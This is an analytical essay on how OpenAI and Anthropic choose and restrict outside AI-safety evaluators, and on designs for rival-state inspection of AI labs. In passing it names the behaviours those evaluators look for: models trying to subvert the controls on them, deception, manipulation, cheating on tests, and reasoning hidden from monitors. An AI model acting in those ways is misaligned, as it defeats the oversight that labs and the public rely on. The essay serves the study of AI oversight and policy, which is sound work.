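OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own evaluators, and both rely mainly on vetting them and limiting what they can see. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements for staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work inside the company. METR had started work at Anthropic about a month earlier. Evaluators are not assigned at random under any of these agreements.

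### What OpenAI agreed with each organisation

Apollo Research's team of six will study whether training encourages OpenAI's models to subvert the controls on them or on later models. It will also study whether tests can provoke such attempts, whether the attempts happen when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI promised to provide selected models (some of them unreleased), training data, test results and records of behaviour that its monitors had flagged for the first stage.

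Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed about the pilot's scope. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said OpenAI believed the pilot covered only "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. METR may test copies of the model saved during the run and read records of what the model did and what the monitors caught. The agreement specifies which run METR studies, but METR decides what to look for in that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

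Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model while it works. Its results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to fix problems in training, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a company that mainly helps a lab debug its models is less of an outside check.

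Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. It published its terms in some detail in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

- **Access.** For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
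- **Staff.** OpenAI must approve each person beforehand and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- **Payment and devices.** Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI covers the cost of computing and supplies the devices and a temporary workspace.
- **Redaction.** OpenAI sees the report before publication and may request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Transluce can say publicly if this meaningfully affected its conclusions.
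- **Appeal.** Disputes go to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

The redaction term is broad, since almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and this restriction may matter more. One of the main arguments for embedding evaluators was that they could find problems before a model's release, but the ban keeps such findings from the public. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is part of the organisation under inspection. If an IAEA inspector is dissatisfied, by contrast, the agency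 can complain to a board of many governments.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out general protocols for all such assessments, including conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the company has adopted a form of post-assignment commitment. Under California law, as discussed earlier, OpenAI can enforce such terms against an evaluation organisation more easily than it can stop a former evaluator from taking a job.

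### Conversations with OpenAI's staff

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI approves a list of employees whom the evaluators may speak to. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo is also not allowed to publish anything based on what employees said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

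Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

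These rules have two reasonable aims, to prevent leaks and to prevent steering. An unplanned conversation can easily turn to secrets unrelated to the assessment, and a list of approved contacts makes this less likely. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from an evaluator who presents one employee's complaint as fact.

But the contact rule also means that an employee who is not on the list cannot raise a concern with Apollo in confidence. The people with the most worrying information may be the least willing to let their employer know they are sharing it. The confirmation rule gives OpenAI a say over evidence it has an interest in suppressing. Apollo's right to report a refusal makes refusing riskier, because several refusals would look bad even if readers could not see the statements.

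### METR's work at Anthropic

METR's access at Anthropic is broader on paper, because Anthropic promised it what the company's own risk-assessment teams get rather than a selection for each project. METR has also already published a report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which appeared on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. NPR noted that the report raised concern among researchers about how close the leading companies are to having AI build its successors without human help.

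Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its conclusion, but readers could not check much of the reasoning behind it. The three safeguards would not have prevented this, because Anthropic feared what competitors would learn from the report, however trustworthy the inspectors were.

METR disclosed in the same assessment that one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The research on patent examiners and credit analysts gives most reason to worry about this kind of conflict. The published result does not appear to favour Anthropic, and in a separate review METR said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But outsiders cannot tell whether a team without that conflict would have been harsher, and the redactions make this harder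 to judge.

### The three safeguards in each agreement

| Agreement | Random assignment | Nationality rule | Post-assignment commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | No, OpenAI chose Apollo | No stated rule | OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | No, OpenAI chose Goodfire | No stated rule | The same protocols |
| OpenAI and METR | No, OpenAI chose METR | No stated rule | The same protocols |
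| OpenAI and Transluce | No, OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each person | No stated rule, but OpenAI may screen for security | The same protocols. Transluce's own list of terms mentions no limit on later jobs |
| Anthropic and METR | No, Anthropic chose METR | No stated rule | No announced limit on later jobs |

The public record contains nothing about evaluators' nationality. Transluce's terms do not mention citizenship, and OpenAI's protocols have no section on it. A lab that screens people for "security" could still turn away every Chinese citizen without telling the public, much as a government can quietly refuse IAEA inspectors from a rival state. Export rules could also require a lab to keep some foreign citizens away from particular material. To find out whether nationality plays a part, an outsider would need to know whom the labs had refused and why.

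The labs have considered other measures against leaks. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies feared evaluators might take secrets to competitors (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 13 October 2026). One of them said the talks covered having lab employees observe the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

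A ban on working at two labs at once would matter most for METR, which has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the ban applied to individuals, METR could use separate teams and limit what the teams told each other. If it applied to whole organisations, each lab would lose one of very few qualified evaluators. In either case, someone could still move straight from one lab to the other unless a cooling-off period also applied.

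Observers would make it harder for evaluators to copy material and might notice questions outside the assignment. They would also discourage employees from speaking frankly and could learn the test questions that evaluators try to keep from the lab.

### When the lab chooses the evaluator

OpenAI does not appear to have avoided organisations with a reputation for harshness, though a lab that picks its own evaluators can. Mowshowitz criticises the access terms but calls all four organisations good picks. METR had already examined the Hugging Face break-in, and Apollo has published unflattering findings about OpenAI's models.

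Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce therefore has to write its first report while OpenAI is still deciding how much access to give it next time. Like the Italian auditors who hoped for reappointment, Transluce has a reason to be lenient, even though it refuses payment.

OpenAI's power to approve individual staff could have a similar effect. The company has good reasons to ask for it, since it would be careless to admit someone with an undisclosed stake in a competitor. But it could also use this power to refuse someone who had criticised it. An organisation that expected a refusal might not propose that person, and then there would be no record of a refusal.

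Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI declined. It could also publish how many staff OpenAI refused and the general reason for each refusal, without naming anyone. Readers could then see whether refusals "for confidentiality" rose suddenly after a critical report.

A lottery could also work within a single organisation. Suppose an evaluator proposed ten qualified people for five places, and the lab could refuse at most two of them, in writing. If it refused two, a draw would give each of the remaining eight a 62.5% chance. The lab could still keep out a real security risk, but it could not assemble the team it wanted. However, a drawn team may lack a particular skill or have trouble working together, which would matter in a six-week pilot.

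Choosing organisations by lot makes less sense for these agreements because it could waste an organisation's expertise. Goodfire, for example, specialises in the inner workings of models, but a draw could assign it to review documents about safety procedures. The independent matching by skill described earlier would suit these agreements better.

### The dispute over publication

In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But according to Reuters, both companies sought significant control over publication in the negotiations that followed, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets.

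The disagreement is partly about what counts as a secret. Another person who knew about past dealings with the labs told Reuters that the information a lab most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. One example is how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which bears on risk and would also interest competitors.

Reuters described both companies as seeking valuations of a trillion dollars or more in possible stock-market listings. An alarming report published shortly before a listing could cost investors billions, which gives a lab a financial reason, apart from protecting secrets, to delay or weaken the report. The lab may also worry that an evaluator with strong views about AI will publish when it would do the most damage.

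The seven principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published on 22 September also included a period for fixing problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Computer-security researchers commonly accept such delays, because announcing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. This reason for delay is weaker when the finding is that a company's safety procedures are poor, since the public cannot exploit that and may have good reason to know it immediately.

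The agreed terms mostly let evaluators state their conclusions and let labs withhold evidence. Anthropic may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo has the same protection at OpenAI. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect a reader's ability to judge its conclusions. These terms are much better than giving labs a veto, but readers must trust the evaluator, and suspicion of steering is most damaging when they can't check the evidence themselves. A second evaluator with access to the unredacted material could confirm, without revealing the evidence, that it supports the conclusion.

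### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dispute over the dismissals concerns what employees may tell an evaluator. OpenAI had asked METR to audit the Hugging Face break-in independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

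Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI has not made that accusation publicly. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several breaches of its information-handling rules, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes a company statement that the decision followed "a thorough investigation".

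In a joint letter published on 8 October, the researchers denied doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They also denied telling *The Information*, a technology news site, about worries that OpenAI could not monitor its Astra model properly. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked.

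OpenAI's case is stronger than its critics tend to acknowledge. A company's agreement to show an evaluator certain material means little if individual employees can decide to share more. A lab that could not enforce its own limits would probably admit fewer evaluators. OpenAI may also have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees.

The researchers argue that, in practice, an evaluator's technical contact answers many questions that no agreement anticipated and has to judge each time what the evaluator needs. If the company can later call one of those answers a breach without saying which, a sensible contact will share as little as possible. Without the specific allegations, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a serious leak or ordinary cooperation.

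The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, so that work did not end. The restrictions on Apollo's contact with employees are closer to the loss of access the letter warned about, although OpenAI might have wanted them even without the dismissals.

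A clear written rule for employees might have prevented this dispute, though safeguards on evaluators would not have. Such a rule could list what a technical contact may share without asking and name someone who must answer other requests within a day.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's letter and standard

Evaluators have tried to set common terms so that each organisation does not have to negotiate alone with a much richer company. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published its open letter on 18 September, six days after the pledges by Amodei and Altman. The AI Evaluator Forum asked for five things:

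1. Evaluators should be independent of the labs, control what they write, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
2. Each lab should admit several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, with redactions only for a limited time and to protect critical interests such as security or privacy.
4. Labs should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive such a conflict.
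5. Evaluators should have the same access as a lab's highly privileged employees, including frank one-to-one conversations with staff.

The letter is mainly about protecting evaluators from labs. Its requests do not include random assignment, a nationality rule or a limit on later jobs, and it offers little to reassure labs worried about spying.

OpenAI's November agreements meet the second condition better than the fifth. Transluce's chief executive and chief scientist signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later their organisation accepted access that it says is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may have been right to accept, since a limited pilot can lead to a better one. But its decision also shows how weak an evaluator's bargaining position is if the lab can choose someone else.

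The Forum's AEF-1 standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is more detailed. It contains a checklist that evaluators can publish with a report to show the conditions they worked under. METR used it for a report in May, and Transluce will use it for its OpenAI pilot.

Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard has serious loopholes. People involved in the project had pointed him to AEF-1 in response to his earlier writing that the Forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through donors and former employees.

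| Conflict | What AEF-1 requires | Bak-Coleman's example |
|---|---|---|
| Recent jobs and pending offers | The checklist asks only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the lab or a direct competitor | The METR evaluator in job talks with Anthropic, for whom the answer was "No" |
| A competitor's stake in the evaluator | The evaluator must disclose the stake. The lab under evaluation may not control the evaluator, but no clause expressly bars control by a competitor | Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI |
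| Hope of future access | A general duty to disclose potential conflicts | An invented evaluator who writes a kind report because he wants another invitation |

He is right about the first gap. The checklist would also miss someone who left a lab last month. His example is a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on METR's May report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention that person's recent job. Scientific journals usually ask about past interests too. *PNAS*, a leading American journal, counts those from the previous 48 months.

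But AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and METR did disclose the job talks. Only someone who read the full assessment, rather than just the checklist, would have known about them. Adding a checklist question about the past four years and any current job talks would fix this with little effort. Many evaluators used to work at labs and would have to disclose that, but disclosure wouldn't disqualify them. Disclosure is probably not enough when an evaluator is in active job talks with the lab under assessment, and stepping aside would be safer.

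Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, invested in Goodfire. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to press reports that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire is said to have turned the idea down. These connections could lead people to suspect Goodfire of spying on OpenAI for Anthropic or of being lenient toward OpenAI as a potential buyer. There is no public evidence of either, and Bak-Coleman notes that the announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI presumably knew of the investment and wanted Goodfire's skills anyway, which suggests that it did not consider the risk of a leak very high.

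Bak-Coleman mentions a rule from American heart-disease guidelines that might suit such cases. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, Goodfire could analyse a model while people without Goodfire's connections drew the conclusions about OpenAI's safety.

Better disclosure would do little to reduce the influence of evaluators' hope for future access. Readers can already see that Transluce wants to return to OpenAI in 2027, but this does not remove the motive. A lab could weaken the motive by committing, before the first report appears, to a fixed series of assessments. A law guaranteeing access would weaken it further.

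The Forum could fairly answer that it calls these conditions a minimum and wrote in its letter that "far more work will be necessary". The standard at least gives critics something specific to check. Much of Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from disclosures that evaluators and labs made themselves, which supports disclosure but doesn't justify leaving the gaps open.

### The charge of ideological bias

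Some people distrust evaluators because of their beliefs rather than their jobs or investments. Effective altruism is a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many of its supporters consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers facing humanity. Critics of AI safety research have long argued that the movement's donors and ideas shape the field's conclusions, and evaluation organisations recruit from that field. These critics argue that an evaluator who already expects a catastrophe will tend to read an ambiguous result as a warning. That would steer the evaluation's findings even if the evaluator were sincere.

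OpenAI has reason to be sensitive about this. In November 2023 its board removed Altman, who returned several days later, saying that he had not been consistently candid with its members. Two of the four directors behind the decision had ties to effective altruism, and Vinod Khosla, an early investor in the company, publicly blamed the movement's influence. Many people in the industry came to see the movement as a threat to companies like theirs.

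People who share the belief that AI is dangerous may still be careful about evidence. They have a reason to want accurate measurements, because false alarms make later warnings less credible. Staffing safety evaluations only with people who see little danger would also be odd, like barring doctors who worry about disease from inspecting hospitals.

The charge is also hard to test because the same ties can suggest opposite biases. Some of Anthropic's early investors were prominent supporters of effective altruism, so an evaluator from those circles might be too alarmed about AI but too trusting of Anthropic. A critic could take the worrying conclusion of METR's report on Anthropic as a sign of alarmism, while METR's defenders could take it as proof of independence from the company.

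The three safeguards on inspectors offer little help here. A lottery does not correct a bias that most people in the pool share. A rule against hiring effective altruists would be even cruder than a nationality rule, because people can stop using the label, and it would exclude many of the few qualified evaluators. Cooling-off periods restrict the jobs evaluators take later and do not address what they already believe.

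The Forum's request for several organisations with different viewpoints is more promising. Two teams that expect different results could agree on what each possible result would mean, study the same model, and then publish any remaining disagreement. OpenAI's four evaluators mostly study different questions, so they will rarely check one another's judgement. Apollo and METR overlap most, since both are looking for misbehaviour that arises during training.

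## Proposals to let rival states inspect each other's AI labs

OpenAI and Anthropic worry that an evaluator might take their secrets to a competitor. If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development and inspect each other's labs, some inspectors would already be working for the competitor. Neither government has adopted such an agreement, but several groups have worked out what one might contain.

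### Whole-Lab Inspection

On 5 August 2026, AI Frontiers published a proposal called Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work on site at leading AI companies in each other's countries, where they could question employees and examine the hardware. They would also get read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of computing use.

The inspectors would enforce limits such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own. AI Frontiers argues that enforcement needs no new technology, because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors could use AI agents to search these records for violations.

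This speed is the proposal's main attraction. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), an ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Whole-Lab Inspection gives up that protection to start sooner. It has no rules on how governments would select inspectors, whether the host country could refuse any, or what inspectors could do afterwards. It relies instead on the argument that spying by inspectors would make little difference.

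### Would inspectors add much to existing leaks?

AI Frontiers expects that a rival state would still get into labs by bribing insiders, hacking or planting spyware in hardware, even if the labs stopped leaks from staff turnover and publication. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that security at the leading American labs is far too weak to stop a determined state.

For the argument to work, security must be weak and the rival must already be getting roughly what inspectors would see, and roughly as soon. Scher doubts that companies can keep out a well-resourced state, but thinks the secrets it steals might lag behind the latest research. A thief may also get only fragments, while an inspector could find out which of fifty experiments worked and ask the researchers why.

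Inspectors could also make other kinds of theft easier. AI Frontiers proposes letting them see as much as a company's chief information security officer, the executive responsible for protecting its systems. An inspector with that access would learn where the defences are weak, and could remember how the lab protects its model weights and tell hackers.

The argument also gets weaker as labs improve their security. If a new training method reaches the rival after three months through ordinary leaks but after one month through an inspector, the inspector shortens the lab's lead by two months. If better security delays the ordinary leaks to twelve months, the inspector shortens the lead by eleven months, and the lab has wasted much of what it spent on security.

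A better defence is that a working agreement makes stolen methods less useful. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for large training runs to check that it contains no new methods of the kind the agreement restricts. A Chinese lab that used a stolen American method in such a run would risk exposure, as would an American lab that used a stolen Chinese one. Stolen methods would remain useful mainly in a hidden project, or if the agreement collapsed.

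The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task) until 2040. One reader wanted Chinese officials and researchers to be constantly present in American labs, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that if someone discovered a far more efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it and either could use it in secret.

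The scenario's recommended policy, Plan A, would instead make AI research open, an idea discussed in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. Inspectors would then have few research secrets to steal, although model weights and security arrangements would still need protection. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each side would still have to trust the inspectors, and trust the other side not to use inspections to gather intelligence.

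### A draft treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty with detailed rules for inspections. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for medium-sized ones. A technical body would coordinate the checks under an executive council initially made up of the United States and China.

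| | Whole-Lab Inspection | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies inspectors | The United States and China | The United States and China for training runs and for auditors inside high-risk organisations. The technical body keeps lists for challenge inspections |
| Who may refuse them | No rule | For challenge inspections, the accusing and the accused state must both approve the team |
| Citizenship | No rule beyond the two countries involved | No ban, but foreign inspectors may get less physical access at sensitive sites |
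| Limits on information | Digital access is read-only | Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training site |
| Secrecy | No rule | Challenge inspectors pass on only what is relevant to the treaty |
| Random assignment | None | None in the articles on training, chips, research and inspections |
| Limits on later jobs | None | None in the same articles |

The executive council must agree unanimously before a challenge inspection can happen, so the United States and China could each block any inspection of their own sites. Either government would therefore have little need to object to individual inspectors or use its right to reject a challenge team.

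The secrecy rule is also weaker than it looks. Challenge inspectors must leave out irrelevant secrets, but the technical body has to give Washington and Beijing everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, so whatever an inspector reports to it also reaches the rival government. Each government would also run its own verification effort, drawing on its intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues expect both to insist on reaching their own conclusions, which seems realistic.

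The treaty would cancel any secrecy agreement that stops someone from reporting a violation. Inspectors need this exception because a host lab could otherwise use a secrecy agreement to hide cheating. But an inspector could abuse it by reporting a valuable training method as a suspected violation.

### Letting people inspect the hardware and computers the code

Harack and colleagues try to reduce what inspectors learn in the first place. They conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes combines simple verification devices inside data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust to analyse confidential material.

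This would separate inspecting hardware from assessing code and models. People would check that the devices and the shared data centre were genuine. A lab's code could then be analysed inside the shared centre, which would release only the answer.

People who check hardware don't need to understand the latest training methods, and they would learn little about them. *Summary* (2026), from MIRI, where Scher works, describes similar visits in which inspectors count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. More people could do this work than could assess a training run, so a lottery to assign inspectors would have a larger pool to draw on. The host would also have less reason to refuse anyone.

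Until such systems exist, people will have to examine the sensitive material. Washington would trust a report on a Chinese lab most if Americans wrote it, but Beijing would suspect American inspectors of spying more than any others. The same problem would arise with Chinese inspectors in American labs.

### Inspectors from the rival state

Whole-Lab Inspection resolves this conflict in favour of the inspecting government, whose inspectors report directly to it. Inspectors under the INF Treaty also reported to their own governments, but they could recognise a missile from the outside.

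Random assignment would stop China from sending its best chip designer to the one American lab whose chip work it wanted to copy, and would stop a lab from cultivating a particular inspector in advance. But neither random assignment nor a commitment about what inspectors do afterward would stop them from telling their own government what they learn, and that government could combine reports from different labs. The host would have to rely on escorts, limited access and a right of refusal.

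The inspecting government also risks defections, because the draft treaty would require states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Beijing might fear that an inspector living in San Francisco would defect, so it might choose people who are loyal, or who have relatives in China, over people who are more skilled.

### Neutral staff from third countries

Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new international inspectorate modelled on the OPCW. It would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and similar data, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity could trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse a powerful rival. According to Uppsala University, a more cautious team at the same event recommended that governments start by overseeing labs directly and build an international body over the longer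 term.

This is the only one of the four designs that could make full use of all three safeguards. No published proposal seems to combine a lottery, eligibility by country and a promise not to join a competing AI effort, but the case for doing so would go roughly like this:

1. The inspectorate excludes American and Chinese citizens, whose governments have the most to gain from spying or a slanted report.
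2. Either government may have recruited someone from a third country, so each can strike a few names.
3. A public draw assigns the remaining inspectors, so neither government can count on getting an agent into a particular lab.
4. Inspectors promise not to work for an AI developer in either country for a fixed period, which makes it harder for a company to reward them for secrets or a favourable finding.

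The weakness is the small number of qualified people. Suppose 200 people in the world could do the job and would accept it, and 150 of them are American or Chinese. Excluding those two nationalities leaves 50. If each government then strikes ten different names, 30 people remain for 20 posts. A spy who was not struck would have a 67% chance of getting a post, compared with 10% if the posts were drawn from all 200. There should be fewer spies among the 30, but the lottery would do little to keep out any who remained.

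The two governments would also disagree about who is neutral. Beijing might object to a British engineer because Britain is an American ally, and Washington might object to a Singaporean who had worked for Alibaba. Even if they agreed on the staff, neither would likely stake its security on a report from neutral inspectors alone.

### Mixed pairs

The draft treaty requires inspectors from both sides to approve each medium-sized training run, so one dishonest inspector cannot conceal a violation. A lab could also require both inspectors to be present whenever either sees sensitive material, and log each viewing. The log would narrow the list of suspects after a leak, but the foreign inspector would still remember the material.

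Requiring two approvals also gives inspectors a new way to favor their own country's companies. Either inspector may withhold approval, and the treaty's article on training sets no deadline, so a Chinese inspector could delay an American company's model to help a Chinese competitor, and the Americans could retaliate. The treaty's dispute process requires the accused government to explain itself within five days, but the executive council can act against that government only if both governments agree.

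Scher suggests a related arrangement for interviews, in which an official from the researcher's own country could sit in to guard against misconduct. This would make it harder for a foreign inspector to threaten or recruit the researcher. But if the researcher's own government had ordered the violation, few researchers would report it in front of one of its officials. OpenAI's list of approved contacts creates a similar problem, with less at stake.

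Inspectors would work in pairs, with one citizen of each country. Assigning partners by lottery would help to prevent collusion between them. If each country had 20 inspectors, an inspector would have only a 5% chance of getting the same partner next time. Each government could enforce only the promises made by its own inspectors.

### Domestic inspectors whose work the rival can check

Under this design, American inspectors would inspect American labs and Chinese inspectors Chinese ones. The host would have less to fear from its own citizens, but the rival would have little reason to believe them. So the rival would need a way to check their work without seeing everything they saw.

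One way is for domestic inspectors to record what they find and publish a fingerprint of each record, as described earlier for the lottery, so that nobody could alter a record later without being detected. The rival would pick some records at random only after the fingerprints were published. A mixed pair could examine those records in a secure room, or an agreed computer program could check them and release only the result.

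If the rival rechecked 20% of the records, it would have a 20% chance of catching a single false record, a 67% chance of catching at least one of five, and an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. A banned training run that lasted months would probably need many false records, so even modest rechecking could deter it.

But a fingerprint cannot show that a record is complete, and domestic inspectors might leave an entire data centre out of the record. The rival would still need its own estimate of how many chips the other country has. The draft treaty would also let inspectors rerun declared computing jobs to see whether the results match. Scher proposes AI tools that review a lab's code and report only possible violations, though he warns that outsiders would have to confirm that the tools had been given all the right code and that nobody had manipulated them. *A system overview for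 near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes equipment for existing data centres that would check how the centres are used while protecting secrets.

Neither country seems ready to run such a system. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026) argues that neither government has an institution with both the technical ability to evaluate models and authority over national security. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's AI safety body did not appear to be set up to test leading models itself. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the community working on AI treaty verification in mainland China as essentially nonexistent.

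| Design | Random assignment | Nationality rule | Post-assignment commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival nationals | Hides who will go where, but all report to one government | Only the rival's citizens may serve | Almost useless against leaks to the inspector's own government |
| Neutral staff | Useful if the pool is large | Excludes citizens of both rivals | Useful, and the inspectorate can tie pay to it |
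| Mixed pairs | Makes collusion between partners harder | One citizen from each side | Each government can bind only its own inspector |
| Domestic inspectors | Reduces leniency towards labs and can select records for rechecking | Only the host's citizens may serve | Easiest to enforce, under the host's own law |

For a first agreement, the most promising option seems to be for domestic inspectors to do the inspections and mixed pairs to do random rechecks, because foreign inspectors would see a sample of the records instead of the whole lab. In an emergency, governments might not have time to set this up, and might accept Whole-Lab Inspection despite the spying if they feared uncontrolled AI more than losing their secrets.

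### Enforcing a promise made by a foreign inspector

Suppose a Chinese inspector at OpenAI promises to keep its secrets and not to join a Chinese AI company for two years, then returns to Beijing and joins one the next month. Even if American law upheld the promise, the United States could do little to the inspector. It has no extradition treaty with China, and Chinese law forbids the extradition of Chinese citizens. Treaties also often give inspectors immunity for their official work.

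Private arbitration is not a reliable way around this. Both countries belong to the New York Convention, under which national courts enforce arbitration awards made abroad. But both apply it only to commercial disputes, and a dispute over a government inspector's promise may not count as one.

The inspector's own government would therefore have to enforce the promise. A treaty could require each state to make leaks by its inspectors a crime. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it requires members to apply their criminal laws to banned activities by their own citizens abroad. China might punish one of its inspectors for selling American secrets to a private company if it wanted the United States to punish Americans who sold Chinese secrets. But it would not have the same reason to punish an inspector who gave the secrets to Chinese intelligence.

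The alternative is to penalise the government. Each state could deposit money with a neutral institution and lose it if one of its inspectors leaked. By the formula used earlier for individuals, if a stolen method were worth $1 billion to a state and the chance of proving the leak were 10%, the deposit would have to exceed $10 billion. Both countries could afford that, but they would have to agree on who decides whether a leak occurred. Leaks would be hard to prove because researchers at different labs often arrive at the same idea independently. The host could also expel the rival's inspectors, but it would probably lose its own access in return.

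The draft treaty suggests tracking the employment of researchers who have worked in restricted fields. States could track former inspectors in the same way to enforce a ban on certain jobs. The host state could then refuse visas to inspectors who broke the ban and impose sanctions on any company that hired them. These penalties might deter a company that sells its products abroad, but they would not deter a secret military laboratory.

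Scher also suggests sting operations, in which undercover agents offer researchers work on a banned project to see who accepts. Similar offers could test former inspectors. But if the United States made such an offer to a Chinese inspector, China would probably see it as an attempt to recruit a spy, so the inspector's own government or an international body would have to run the test.

An international inspectorate would have more control over neutral staff, because wherever they lived, it could withhold part of their pay until the cooling-off period ended. That might deter an inspector tempted by an ordinary job offer, but a government that badly wanted the secrets could easily pay more than the amount withheld.
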